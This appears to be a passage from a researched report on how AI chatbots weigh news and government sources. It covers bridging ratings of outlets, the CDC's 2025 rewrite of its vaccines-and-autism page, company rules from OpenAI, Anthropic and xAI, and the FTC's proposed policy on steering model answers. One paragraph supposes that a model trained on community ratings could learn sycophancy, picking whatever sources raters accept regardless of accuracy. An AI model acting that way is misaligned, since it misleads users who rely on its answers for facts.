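A developer could apply the same formula to outlets. People would rate CNN, Fox News and Reuters instead of notes, and each outlet would get a score for the trust that raters' politics don't explain. A language model could use those scores to weight its sources. No company or group of editors would have to choose the approved outlets, which would address much of what Newsmax and Larry Sanger object to.

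Few outlets would score well under bridging because only a handful have the trust of both parties, and those seldom cover the most disputed subjects. A defender of bridging could reply that low scores can still rank outlets. If Reuters scored slightly higher than CNN, a model could prefer Reuters when the two conflicted.

Rating an outlet is also harder than rating a note. A rater can check a few sentences and a link in a minute or two, but nobody can check everything an outlet publishes, so most people would rate its reputation, which opinion polls already measure. A developer could avoid this by finding which outlets appear most often in existing notes that both camps accept. Raters would then have judged each outlet's evidence as it was used in a note. The results would still depend on what volunteers chose to cite. An outlet they cited mostly to correct obvious hoaxes would score higher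 than one they cited in difficult arguments.

Bridging also needs many raters for each item. This is less of a problem for outlets than for posts, because there are far fewer outlets and their ratings can accumulate over years, but it is still a problem for new sites. ChatGPT was citing the Kalamazoo Beacon about five weeks after its operator registered it. Few people would have rated it by then, and those who had might have taken it for a local newspaper. A model could give unrated sites a low score by default, but that would also penalize honest new ones.

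The most serious objection is that opposing political camps can agree on something false. In early 2003 most Americans in both parties believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and a source that said so would easily have won approval from both. The opposite error is more common, in which a note supporting a true claim never appears because the claim divides the camps. De and colleagues cite evidence that notes tend to appear on topics that are easier to check, so the system is least useful on the contested questions where a model most needs help.

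A model can treat a Community Note as strong evidence that a post is misleading, and the absence of a note as almost no evidence either way. Suppose X puts a note on 10% of misleading posts and, by mistake, on 0.3% of accurate ones. Seeing a note multiplies the odds that a post is misleading by 0.1/0.003, or about 33. Seeing no note multiplies them by 0.9/0.997, or about 0.9, which barely changes them. Notes can therefore help a model reject some false claims, but not decide whom to believe about the rest.

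Groups can also organise to change a note's ratings. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that corrected a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached helpful status in about three hours. The account that had posted the story asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and the note lost its status about a day later. The Tow Center found at least 20 similar appeals by that channel and another. If the ratings also decided which outlets chatbots believed, groups would have much more to gain from such campaigns.

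Some developers have already used community ratings to train a language model. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that AI writers should learn from volunteers' ratings while humans kept the final decision. One of the Community Writer's two versions of Grok now has extra training on what people previously found helpful. Li and Bakker tried the simpler method of instructing their AI writer to look for sources from across the political spectrum.

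These methods apply bridging to whole notes, so they affect a model's choice of sources only indirectly. A model trained on ratings could usefully learn that both camps accept a court document more readily than a newspaper's account of it. It could equally learn a form of sycophancy towards both camps, choosing whatever source raters will accept, whether or not that source is right.

Other developers would find it hard to copy X's approach. According to Miller and colleagues, X prohibits using its programming interface or content to train a foundation or frontier model. A rival would probably have to recruit its own raters from both camps.

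## The CDC's changed page on vaccines and autism

The models that Schuster and colleagues tested preferred government agencies to every other type of source. That preference is a problem when an agency reverses its position without new evidence. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, did this on 19 November 2025, when it replaced its web page on vaccines and autism.

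### The old and new wording

The old page read "there is no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder". The statement "Vaccines do not cause autism" appeared below this in large type, followed by summaries of some of the CDC's own studies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CDC replaces website on vaccines and autism with false and misleading statements*. On the new page, *Autism and Vaccines*, the CDC calls that statement "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that research has "not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". The agency also says that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link.

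The page still has the old heading, with an asterisk. The CDC originally explained in a footnote that it had kept the heading because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The chair, Bill Cassidy, is a Republican and a doctor, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had needed his vote to become health secretary. Kennedy, a longtime critic of vaccines, had promised Cassidy not to remove the CDC's statements that vaccines do not cause autism.

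Kennedy's department, Health and Human Services (HHS), oversees the CDC. To justify the change, it cited the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of what they publish. HHS argued that the old statement broke this law because no study had shown that the vaccines given to infants do not cause autism. FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* quotes an HHS spokesman who called the change a "common-sense update."

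Medical and autism organisations rejected the new page almost immediately. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), said that more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, had found no link between vaccines and autism. Children's Health Defense, the anti-vaccine group Kennedy founded, celebrated "the biggest health reversal of our lifetime", according to CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*.

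The page has hardly changed since. In July 2026, when the Trump administration wanted Cassidy's vote for its nominee to lead the CDC, the agency replaced the footnote about him with a note that scientists "have not identified the root causes of autism". Cassidy called this a sign of good faith but said the rest of the page was still wrong, according to Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026). The agency also kept a citation to a 2010 study of the hepatitis B vaccine that its publisher had retracted in May over "fundamental methodological flaws", according to NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*.

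### What the studies can rule out

HHS is right that studies have not completely ruled out a link, because no study can show that an effect is exactly zero. Researchers can only show how large an effect could be and still fit their data. Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties* cites a 2019 study by Anders Hviid and colleagues of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine in more than 657,000 children in Denmark. The autism rate was an estimated 7% lower in vaccinated children than in unvaccinated children, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% lower to 2% higher. A large effect on children in general would not fit those figures. HHS objects that such studies ignore children who may be especially vulnerable, but Hviid and colleagues also checked children with an autistic sibling and found no increase in autism among those who were vaccinated.

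HHS has a better argument about the other infant vaccines. Four reviews between 1991 and 2021, by the Institute of Medicine or for HHS, found too little evidence to say whether the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough affects the risk of autism. That lack of evidence doesn't support a link either. Researchers have mostly tested suspected ingredients, including the mercury-based preservative thimerosal and the aluminium that strengthens the immune response, rather than individual vaccines. In July 2025, Hviid and another group of colleagues reported no association between aluminium from vaccines and autism in more than 1.2 million Danish children.

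HHS used that same study to suggest a risk. It picked out a result from the supplementary material, a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome for each extra milligram of aluminium among children born from 2007 to 2018. But the secondary analyses included over 540 comparisons, as FactCheck.org points out. If aluminium had no effect on anything, and each comparison had the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, the expected number of false alarms would be:

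540 × 0.05 = 27

About half of these would point towards harm, so anyone willing to ignore the rest could make a reassuring study look alarming.

An accurate answer to a parent would be that researchers have looked for a link many times and found none, that the evidence is strongest for MMR, and that they have not tested every infant vaccine separately. This answer is slightly more qualified than the old page and very different from the new one.

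### Name, leaders, scientists and research

People who say they trust the CDC might mean its name, its leaders, its career scientists or the research it cites. They rarely had to choose between these before 2025.

The name "CDC" no longer identifies a single position on vaccines and autism. The Washington Times (2025) noticed that, just after the change, another CDC page still told parents that studies "continue to show no relationship between vaccines and autism".

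KFF Health News reported that Kennedy personally ordered the change to the page, and CBS News reported that political appointees made it without involving the agency's staff. The administration had already fired the CDC's previous director, Susan Monarez, 29 days into her job, after she clashed with Kennedy over COVID-19 vaccines.

Demetre Daskalakis, a former senior CDC official quoted in NPR's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025), said the change "blindsided" the agency's career scientists. Debra Houry, the agency's former chief medical officer, also said that scientists had no part in it. She had resigned that August and might not be a neutral witness, but *The Washington Post* and STAT reported the same from officials who still worked there. A former official told *Good Morning America* that several experts used to vet such text before the CDC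 published it.

The research is still in the journals, but the CDC removed scientific reviews of vaccines from its website, so a model that searched only cdc.gov would find less of that research.

A source's statement is evidence only if the source would be less likely to make it if it were false. Text that several scientists had to approve meets this condition fairly well. But Kennedy had promoted a link between vaccines and autism for years before taking office, and he would probably have ordered the change whatever the studies found. The new page should therefore barely change anyone's estimate of how likely a link is.

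Autism researchers made similar distinctions when The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims* (2025) asked whether they still trusted the agency. Maureen Durkin considered most of the CDC's other autism pages accurate. Eric Fombonne would still work with the agency's scientists but would not believe a CDC finding unless the agency had specified its analysis in advance and released all the data and code. A model can't represent either view with a single reliability prior for cdc.gov. It would need at least two, one for the CDC's routine disease counts and another for pages on subjects where the health secretary has intervened.

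### What "prefer government sources" yields

Suppose a developer instructs a model to follow government sources on health, and a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism.

| What the model reads | Answer |
|---|---|
| CDC autism page, October 2025 | There is no link |
| CDC autism page, December 2025, key points | Studies have not ruled out a link |
| CDC autism page, December 2025, heading only | Vaccines do not cause autism |
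| CDC page on vaccines for children, November 2025 | Studies show no relationship |

The rule gave one answer in October, but after the change its answer depended on which page the search system found and which extract of that page it passed to the model. The Food and Drug Administration's website still contradicted the new page, according to HealthDay's *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage* (2025). Telling the model to use the most recent official statement would remove the ambiguity, but it would select the least accurate answer in the table. A model trained mostly on text from before 2025 might even give the new page the credibility that the old one earned.

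Vaccine recommendations pose a similar problem for the rule. In August 2025 the AAP recommended COVID-19 vaccines for all children aged 6 to 23 months, although the CDC had stopped routinely recommending them for healthy children. KFF, a health policy research organisation, noted that such guidelines had generally agreed with federal ones until then. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that a year later, many pediatricians no longer sent families to the CDC for vaccine advice, and some were writing their own.

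Even the federal position became hard to identify. A judge temporarily suspended the appointments of 13 members of the vaccine advisory committee and put recent changes to the childhood schedule on hold. Then, on 10 August 2026, President Trump ordered a reduction in childhood vaccines. Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that Trump publicly blamed the shots for a rise in autism, though the order does not mention autism directly.

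Disagreement over the vaccine schedule is partly about values, such as how much a small benefit is worth, and countries with the same evidence recommend different vaccines. So a model can reasonably give both the CDC's and the AAP's advice, with the reasons for each. But whether vaccines cause autism is a question of fact, and giving both answers equal space would misrepresent the research.

### Whether chatbots changed their answers

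Nobody appears to have published a test of how chatbots or AI search answered this question before and after the CDC changed its page. The closest work misses the change in one way or another:

- KFF asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot about 11 false health claims three times in 2023 and 2024.
- Researchers put questions about vaccines and other medical subjects to five chatbots in February 2025, nine months too early. They judged half the answers inaccurate or incomplete, according to CIDRAP News' *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*.
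- *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) found that leading models endorsed myths about autism more often than people did, but it compared models with people, not answers before and after the change.

The experiments on source preference don't settle the matter either. Schuster and colleagues' results suggest that when two unfamiliar claims conflict, a model would be more likely to choose the one attributed to the CDC. But models have already learned a great deal about vaccines and autism, and GPT-5 usually kept a correct answer when a news site contradicted it. A direct test would give a model the old or the new text, with and without the CDC's name, and compare its answers.

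Robert Böhm and colleagues ran a similar experiment with people, published in *Science* in April 2026. They divided 2,989 American adults into three groups, who read the old text, the new text or neither. Those who read the new text judged vaccines riskier and were less inclined to get recommended ones. They also trusted the CDC less, according to CIDRAP News' *Words matter*, but the text still influenced them. The effect was similar across political affiliations.

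Many Americans are unsure enough about vaccines and autism for a chatbot's answer to matter. By April 2025, 63% of adults had come across the claim of a proven link between the MMR vaccine and autism, according to KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty on Vaccines* (2025). Most called the claim "probably true" or "probably false", and fewer than 5% thought it definitely true. In a 2026 KFF poll reported by HealthDay, 39% of people without a trusted doctor thought it definitely or probably true, compared with 24% of those with one. People who used chatbots weekly for health information were also more likely to believe vaccine myths, but this doesn't show that chatbots misled them, since people without a trusted doctor may use chatbots more. In another KFF poll, a third of adults said they had asked a chatbot about health in the past year.

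### How a layperson can judge between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered how someone without specialist knowledge could choose between two experts who disagree. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), he named five kinds of evidence such a person can use:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each
- what third parties who can assess expertise think of them, including those who award credentials
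- each expert's interests and biases
- each expert's past record

Elizabeth Anderson, also a philosopher, proposed overlapping criteria in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). She argued that laypeople should check whether speakers have relevant expertise, are honest, and are epistemically responsible, meaning that they expose their claims to other researchers and respond to criticism. Laypeople should then find out whether the experts who pass these tests agree. Anderson thought anyone with web access could do this, and a model with a search tool could too.

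A parent comparing the arguments can't rerun the Danish analysis but can see whether each side answers the other's criticisms. Researchers explained what was wrong with HHS's use of the aluminium study. When the CDC revised the page eight months later, it did not respond to them and changed only the footnote. Goldman warns that quick replies may show only skill in debate, but a parent can check the point about 540 comparisons with a calculator.

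Agreement among experts strongly favours the AAP's side, though less than a quick count would suggest. Goldman argues that additional experts add little if they would have agreed anyway. CIDRAP News, Scientific American and FactCheck.org all took the figure of 40 studies from the same AAP statement, and Hviid co-authored Danish studies in 2002, 2019 and 2025. Agreement among separate research groups in seven countries is much harder to explain by shared sources or authors.

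The assessors HHS chose to cite disagree with it about the MMR vaccine. On the new page, HHS acknowledges that reviews found "a high strength of evidence" of no association with autism, but objects that the evidence is only observational. But researchers can't ethically withhold a proven vaccine from children to run a randomised trial. The same assessors left open whether the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough is linked to autism.

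The test of interests is less decisive. Kennedy founded an anti-vaccine group, and Fombonne says he has a conflict of interest from litigation over aluminium in vaccines. But pediatricians earn money from giving vaccines, and the old CDC was defending its own recommendations. Cassidy is a more useful witness because he had voted to confirm Kennedy and was criticising his own party's administration.

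The researchers have the better track record, and one example takes little expertise to follow. Manufacturers had removed thimerosal from nearly all American childhood vaccines by 2001. If it had caused much of the rise in autism, diagnoses should have fallen among children born later, but they kept rising. The 1998 study by Andrew Wakefield that first linked MMR to autism was fraudulent, and the journal retracted it.

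HHS does worst on Anderson's tests of honesty and responsibility. She counts selective use of data as a sign of dishonesty, and HHS gave two unfavourable results from the aluminium study more prominence than its main finding. Kennedy's research into the causes of autism has missed its deadline and produced no evidence against vaccines. Helen Tager-Flusberg, who leads a coalition of autism scientists, told Seitz and Armour that it was "the most closed project that I've ever heard of".

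Together, the tests give a clear result on autism, but they will not persuade everyone. Someone who believes the whole medical profession is corrupt will reject its credentials and consensus. The history of thimerosal might still persuade that person somewhat, because it depends on what happened to diagnoses and not on who is trustworthy.

### Whether the model becomes the authority

Critics can object that a model which contradicts the CDC is overriding an agency that answers to an elected government. Voters can replace a president, who can replace a health secretary, but they have no similar control over a language model. A popular model's mistake also reaches millions of people at once, and a model trained mostly on older text might reject a correct revision just because it differs from that text.

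Elections give officials the authority to set vaccine policy, but an election can't determine whether a vaccine causes autism. Repeating the new page is also a choice between sources, because it means rejecting the CDC's other pages and the published studies. It would let one official edit a website and change the answer millions of people receive.

The model can give a source for each statement instead of presenting the verdict as its own. It can tell the parent that the CDC's page now leaves open the possibility of a link, that Kennedy ordered the wording, and that large studies have found no link. A parent who trusts Kennedy then knows his position and can look at the evidence against it. Anthropic's published principles already allow its model Claude to disagree with official bodies when the evidence supports this.

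Developers can guard against their own politics by setting a rule in advance. For example, a model could give an agency's statement less weight if the agency's leaders changed the statement without new evidence and without consulting the agency's scientists. The rule has to apply whether or not the developers agree with the change. If a future health secretary restored the old page by order alone, the model should not treat the restoration as new evidence that vaccines are safe.

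### When official advice was wrong

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) told the public, as a "fact", that COVID-19 was not airborne. It said the virus spread mainly through droplets that soon fall to the ground, so its advice emphasised distance and hand washing. Specialists in how particles move through air disagreed. In July, 239 scientists supported an open letter by Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton, *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of COVID-19*. Among its examples, the letter cited a restaurant in China where the virus had spread between three tables although video showed no contact between the groups. The scientists were right, but the WHO did not plainly describe the virus as airborne on its public information page until December 2021.

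A model that always deferred to the WHO would have given people bad advice about ventilation during much of the pandemic. Goldman's and Anderson's tests would have worked better by July 2020, though not perfectly. The WHO had official standing and the support of many infection-control doctors, so a simple count of experts could have favoured it. Its critics did better on the tests of argument and relevant expertise, because they had studied airborne particles for years and published evidence that others could check.

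The critics of the WHO and the critics of vaccines both opposed official advice, so a model has to distinguish them by the evidence each group offered and how that evidence held up. In July 2020 a model could have reported the WHO's position and the scientists' objection, and added that opening a window was an easy precaution in case the scientists were right.

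## Company rules on sources and US government pressure

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each published rules for how their models should handle disputed questions, but the rules don't list which sources a model should trust. The US government has also tried to influence how models answer, first as a customer of AI companies and then as a consumer protection regulator.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. The rules are partly goals, since the company usually writes them up to three months ahead of its models' actual behavior, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

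The main rule on sources is headed "Assume an objective point of view". In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told the model to answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. The model should describe the significant perspectives on a topic and give each attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". It should not avoid a topic just because people disagree about it.

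OpenAI doesn't define a reliable source here, explain whose acceptance counts, or give a method for combining acceptance with evidence. In the earlier example, the police report that crime fell, a newspaper reports that it rose, and a podcaster says the police invented the figures. The percentages for acceptance and evidence below are made up.

| Account | Residents who accept it | Share of the evidence | Attention if the model averages the two | Attention if it multiplies them |
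|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 40% | 40% | 40% | 55% |
| Newspaper | 20% | 55% | 37.5% | 38% |
| Podcaster | 40% | 5% | 22.5% | 7% |

The last column is rescaled to total 100%. A model doesn't do this arithmetic, but both methods fit OpenAI's wording, and one gives the podcaster three times as much attention as the other. If acceptance is measured among criminologists, and none of them believes the podcaster, the podcaster's share falls to 2.5% or to nothing. The rule is a form of institutional trust when criminologists are the judges, but it gives popular opinion a good deal of influence when residents are.

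Users and developers can change this default, but only by asking explicitly. A model should answer from the podcaster's point of view if the user asks it to, but not if the user merely quotes the podcaster. OpenAI requires an explicit request so that the change is visible and defaults such as objectivity don't "quietly drift based on vibes". OpenAI therefore allows something close to user-relative trust on request, but doesn't want the model to guess whom the user trusts.

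A developer who builds an app on OpenAI's models can tell the model to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the person using the app may not know about that instruction. The rules are stricter in ChatGPT, where the model must not let third parties introduce biases or omissions that could stop users from forming informed opinions. OpenAI has also promised never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose. That promise doesn't cover source preferences that a model picked up in training, which may be unintended.

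OpenAI has revised the Model Spec three times since October 2025. The company's *Model Release Notes* describe a December update about teenagers and an August 2026 update that clarified how to handle questions with false premises. The latest version, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dates from 29 October 2026 and groups the rules around five values. It keeps the objectivity default, according to the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026). Users and developers can still ask for a viewpoint, and the model still shouldn't guess one. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

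An addition to OpenAI's Model Spec may make the rule harder to follow. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how the model should use past conversations and memories to understand a person's preferences. A model with a memory will often have information about which outlets its user likes. It is supposed to use that information when recommending a podcast but not when answering whether crime rose.

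### Anthropic's constitution and Grok's instructions

Anthropic calls its rules for Claude a constitution. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this puts Claude in tension with official scientific or government bodies. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true, for example. Anthropic says it may also give Claude more specific guidelines, including on how to weigh search results of differing reliability, but the constitution doesn't include them.

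This rule could differ from OpenAI's when the evidence changes before opinion does. In the July 2020 dispute over whether COVID-19 was airborne, a model that gave views attention according to how widely they were accepted would have leaned towards the WHO, while one that followed only the evidence could have given more weight to the WHO's critics. But a model can misjudge the evidence and override an agency that is right. Calibration is also hard to check on questions that events never settle.

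xAI has published Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before each conversation. In a version from July 2025, xAI told Grok to look for sources representing all parties when a question involved current events, subjective claims or statistics. It also told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and that it need not repeat this to the user.

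Of the three companies, only xAI singled out a type of source for suspicion. Its sentence about bias applied to the media but not to governments, companies or podcasters. It also applied only to viewpoints, and a biased newspaper can still report facts accurately, as Wikipedia's editors recognise in their policy. The instruction may have had little effect. In the audit of Senate races before the 2026 midterms, Grok relied on the New York Times more than on any other news outlet, though xAI may have changed its instructions by then.

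### The same question under each rule

Each company's rule leaves the model with a different decision to make about the crime figures.

| Rule | What the model should do | What the model has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Describe the significant accounts, with most attention to the best supported | Which sources are reliable, and whose acceptance counts |
| Anthropic's constitution | Say how likely it is that crime rose, even if this contradicts the police | How strong the newspaper's evidence is |
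| xAI's July 2025 instructions | Look for all three accounts and treat opinions in the newspaper as biased | Whether "the real number rose" is an opinion or a fact |

A model could give the same answer under all three. It could report the police figure, explain that the newspaper found a change in how the police record assaults, and add that the podcaster has offered no evidence. It could also give quite different answers under any one of them, because the rules leave so much to the source preferences the model learned in training. Most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested ranked governments and newspapers above individuals without being told to. Telling such a model to use "reliable sources" probably doesn't change that ranking.

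This also makes the rule hard to enforce. In March 2026 OpenAI released tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). To test whether an answer used reliable sources, someone would first have to decide which sources are reliable.

### The order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that sets two conditions for language models bought by federal agencies. A model must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It must also be politically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build in ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Like OpenAI, Trump did not define "reliable", but he listed ideas the administration objects to, including "unconscious bias, intersectionality,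 and systemic racism".

In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write the two conditions into their contracts and to collect documents from vendors, such as model cards, which describe how a company built and tested a model. Agencies also have to give staff a way to report bad answers. The guidance relies mostly on this paperwork rather than on a government list of correct answers or approved sources.

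The legal case for the order is fairly strong because a government can choose what it buys. Even Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), advocacy groups that oppose the administration's later proposal, wrote that the order "may well be permissible" for models the government buys itself. The order could still affect other users, since a company may find it easier to change a model for everyone than to maintain a separate version for federal agencies.

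The order also puts the government in an odd position as both a customer and a source. Suppose the health department buys a chatbot and an employee asks it whether vaccines cause autism. The department's leaders might consider the CDC's changed page reliable, while most researchers would not. The order gives the contractor no way to tell whose judgment of reliability it has to follow.

### The FTC's theory of deception

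The FTC was already defending its treatment of NewsGuard in court when it released a nine-page proposed policy statement on AI answers on 1 July 2026. The commissioners had approved it 2–0, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The proposal followed a White House executive order of December 2025, which directed the FTC to explain how the law applies when developers alter their models' answers to comply with state laws, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

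The FTC relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC's argument has three steps:

1. AI companies promise accuracy. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit summarises the FTC's view that companies have marketed their models, openly or by implication, as tools that give the best answer possible within technical and resource limits. The FTC quotes xAI, which called Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion", and Anthropic, which said it trained Claude to be "safe, accurate, and secure".
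2. Consumers reasonably believe this and have no reason to expect hidden ideological aims.
3. A company that secretly steers its model towards such an aim therefore deceives them.

Ordinary mistakes don't count as steering. A company can also avoid the charge, but it would have to tell users clearly that it puts other objectives ahead of what they asked for or would expect, according to the FTC's summary, reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The further those objectives are from what users expect, the more prominent the notice has to be. Obeying a state law is no excuse, and the FTC gives Colorado's revised Artificial Intelligence Act as an example of a law that might lead companies to steer.

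The theory could apply to source preferences too. Suppose a company secretly instructs its model to ignore the podcaster. The FTC might have a case if the company did this because it dislikes the podcaster's politics, but not if it did so because the podcaster is often wrong, since the instruction would then make answers more accurate. The FTC could look for the motive in the company's internal messages, as investigators normally do. If the messages were unclear, it would have to judge for itself how reliable the podcaster is.

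### The case for the proposal

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, makes the most sympathetic argument in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026). Americans use AI for financial, legal and medical questions, so FDD considers the integrity of AI answers a consumer protection issue. FDD also thinks the FTC has concentrated on what companies do on purpose and overlooked the important problem of unintended distortion. During the midterms, for example, chatbots promoted fake local newspapers, which no AI company seems to have wanted.

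Other commenters supported part of the proposal. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agreed with the FTC that state AI laws raise free speech problems, but urged the agency to use its own powers with restraint. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, called the FTC's theory novel but noted that others also see a "truth crisis" in generative AI.

The FTC's best point is that users can't see steering. Someone who reads a newspaper for a few weeks will get a sense of its politics, but a chatbot user sees one answer at a time and can't compare it with the answer the model would have given without a hidden instruction. Requiring companies to disclose such instructions is also less restrictive than banning them.

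### The case against it

R Street, a free-market think tank, shares the FTC's dislike of state AI laws but opposes the proposal. Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *Comments of the R Street Institute*, argue that the FTC has confused a state forcing an ideology on AI companies with a company choosing one. To enforce the policy, FTC officials would have to judge whether each company's stated ideology matches its code and its model's answers, and a future administration could use the same power against other views.

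Purnell and Thierer compare language models to video games, whose makers don't have to declare their politics and whose buyers can read reviews. The comparison has limits, because people use language models, unlike video games, to answer factual questions such as whether a medicine is safe. Reviewers test chatbots too, but they can only warn users about steering that shows up in their tests.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF object to the FTC's basic idea of steering because it assumes that a model would give accurate answers if nobody interfered. A model fresh from its first stage of training is not much use for answering questions, and every later stage involves human choices about what a good answer is, so there is no "unaltered" model to return to. The experiments on source preference support this, since two models built from the same Llama model came to prefer different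 sources after further training.

The three groups also point out that the FTC offers no survey or complaint data on what consumers expect. The FTC's own quotations suggest that companies promise different things, such as being "truth-seeking" or being "safe, accurate, and secure". *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Fentonmiller, 2026) adds that the FTC doesn't identify a single deceived consumer. According to *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (BCLP), all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, and the real one concerns a company that exaggerated what its AI tool could do.

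The National Consumer Law Center, which defends low-income consumers, disputes the FTC's premise on different grounds. It argues in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that developers have to remove bias from their systems because the systems will otherwise reproduce inaccurate content. The same applies to news sources. A developer who corrected the unfair verdicts on right-leaning outlets that Loru and colleagues found would be making the model more accurate, although an observer who saw only the instruction might call it political.

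The FTC adds to the doubts by assuming in its AI proposal that officials can tell accuracy from ideology, after treating judgements about accuracy as political in its orders to advertising agencies.

### The First Amendment precedents

The critics rely on a series of Supreme Court decisions about the limits of government power over speech.

| Case | What the Court decided | How it bears on AI answers |
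|---|---|---|
| West Virginia v. Barnette (1943) | Schools can't force pupils to salute the flag, because officials may not prescribe what is orthodox in matters of opinion | The FTC would be ruling on which answers are ideological |
| Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965) | The post office can't hold back foreign communist propaganda until people ask for it | Users have their own right to receive information |
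| Miami Herald v. Tornillo (1974) | Florida can't make a newspaper print replies from candidates it has criticised | Government can't impose balance, even where a few owners dominate |
| Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011) | Video games have full protection | New and interactive media count as speech |
| United States v. Alvarez (2012) | Congress can't make it a crime simply to lie about military medals | A false statement can still have protection |
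| Moody v. NetChoice (2024) | Social media companies express themselves when they choose and arrange other people's posts | Choosing which sources to show is a similar activity |

These cases would make it very hard for the government to order a company to trust Fox News more or the New York Times less. Moody is the most similar case, because a model that picks five pages out of thousands is also selecting other people's speech.

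But none of the cases involved text that a language model wrote. In Moody, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that the answer might be different if a platform left its decisions to an AI tool. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The critics are probably right about source selection, but the courts haven't settled it.

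The First Amendment also doesn't protect false advertising, and the critics accept this. The Future of Free Speech (2026), a research group, writes that the FTC can act against "concrete, material, falsifiable claims in commercial speech". The two sides mainly disagree about whether a slogan such as "truth-seeking" is that kind of claim. TechFreedom argues that it isn't, since encyclopedias and cable news channels have also promised fairness and balance, and the FTC didn't act because it considered those promises impossible to verify. This seems right for vague slogans, but the FTC could check a promise such as "we never tell our model to avoid a news outlet" without deciding which outlets are accurate.

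The FTC published its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) in the government's official journal on 7 July and closed comments on 31 July, but it doesn't appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Even a final statement wouldn't bind companies in the way a law does, because the FTC would still have to sue a company and persuade a court. The Future of Free Speech worries that companies will adjust their models to suit whichever administration is in power to avoid being sued. The Supreme Court recognised a similar danger in Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), when it ruled that a state commission's informal threats to book distributors amounted to censorship.

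### Who may set the rules

Companies have the strongest legal claim to write the rules, but that doesn't make them impartial. AI companies sign licensing deals with some publishers and not others, and xAI's owner also owns X, whose posts Grok can cite. A newspaper that thinks a model underrates it has no obvious place to appeal. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec and a group of staff from different departments approves it, so the company hears many views, mostly from its own staff.

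Governments, unlike companies, answer to voters, but they are also among the sources whose reliability is in dispute. The police publish the crime figures, and the health department controls the CDC's page on vaccines. If the state could punish a company because its model treated official sources as unreliable, a political appointee could change a web page and then demand that chatbots repeat it. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF similarly warn that a future FTC could declare a model's answers on climate science or vaccine safety a "suppression of accuracy".

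OpenAI asked members of the public to compare possible answers, then had a model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. OpenAI reports that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The company notes that the model had also trained on data about human preferences, which likely influenced how it read the rules. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence of public support for the rules than it seems. OpenAI later changed parts of the Model Spec in response to public input, though it decided which suggestions to accept.

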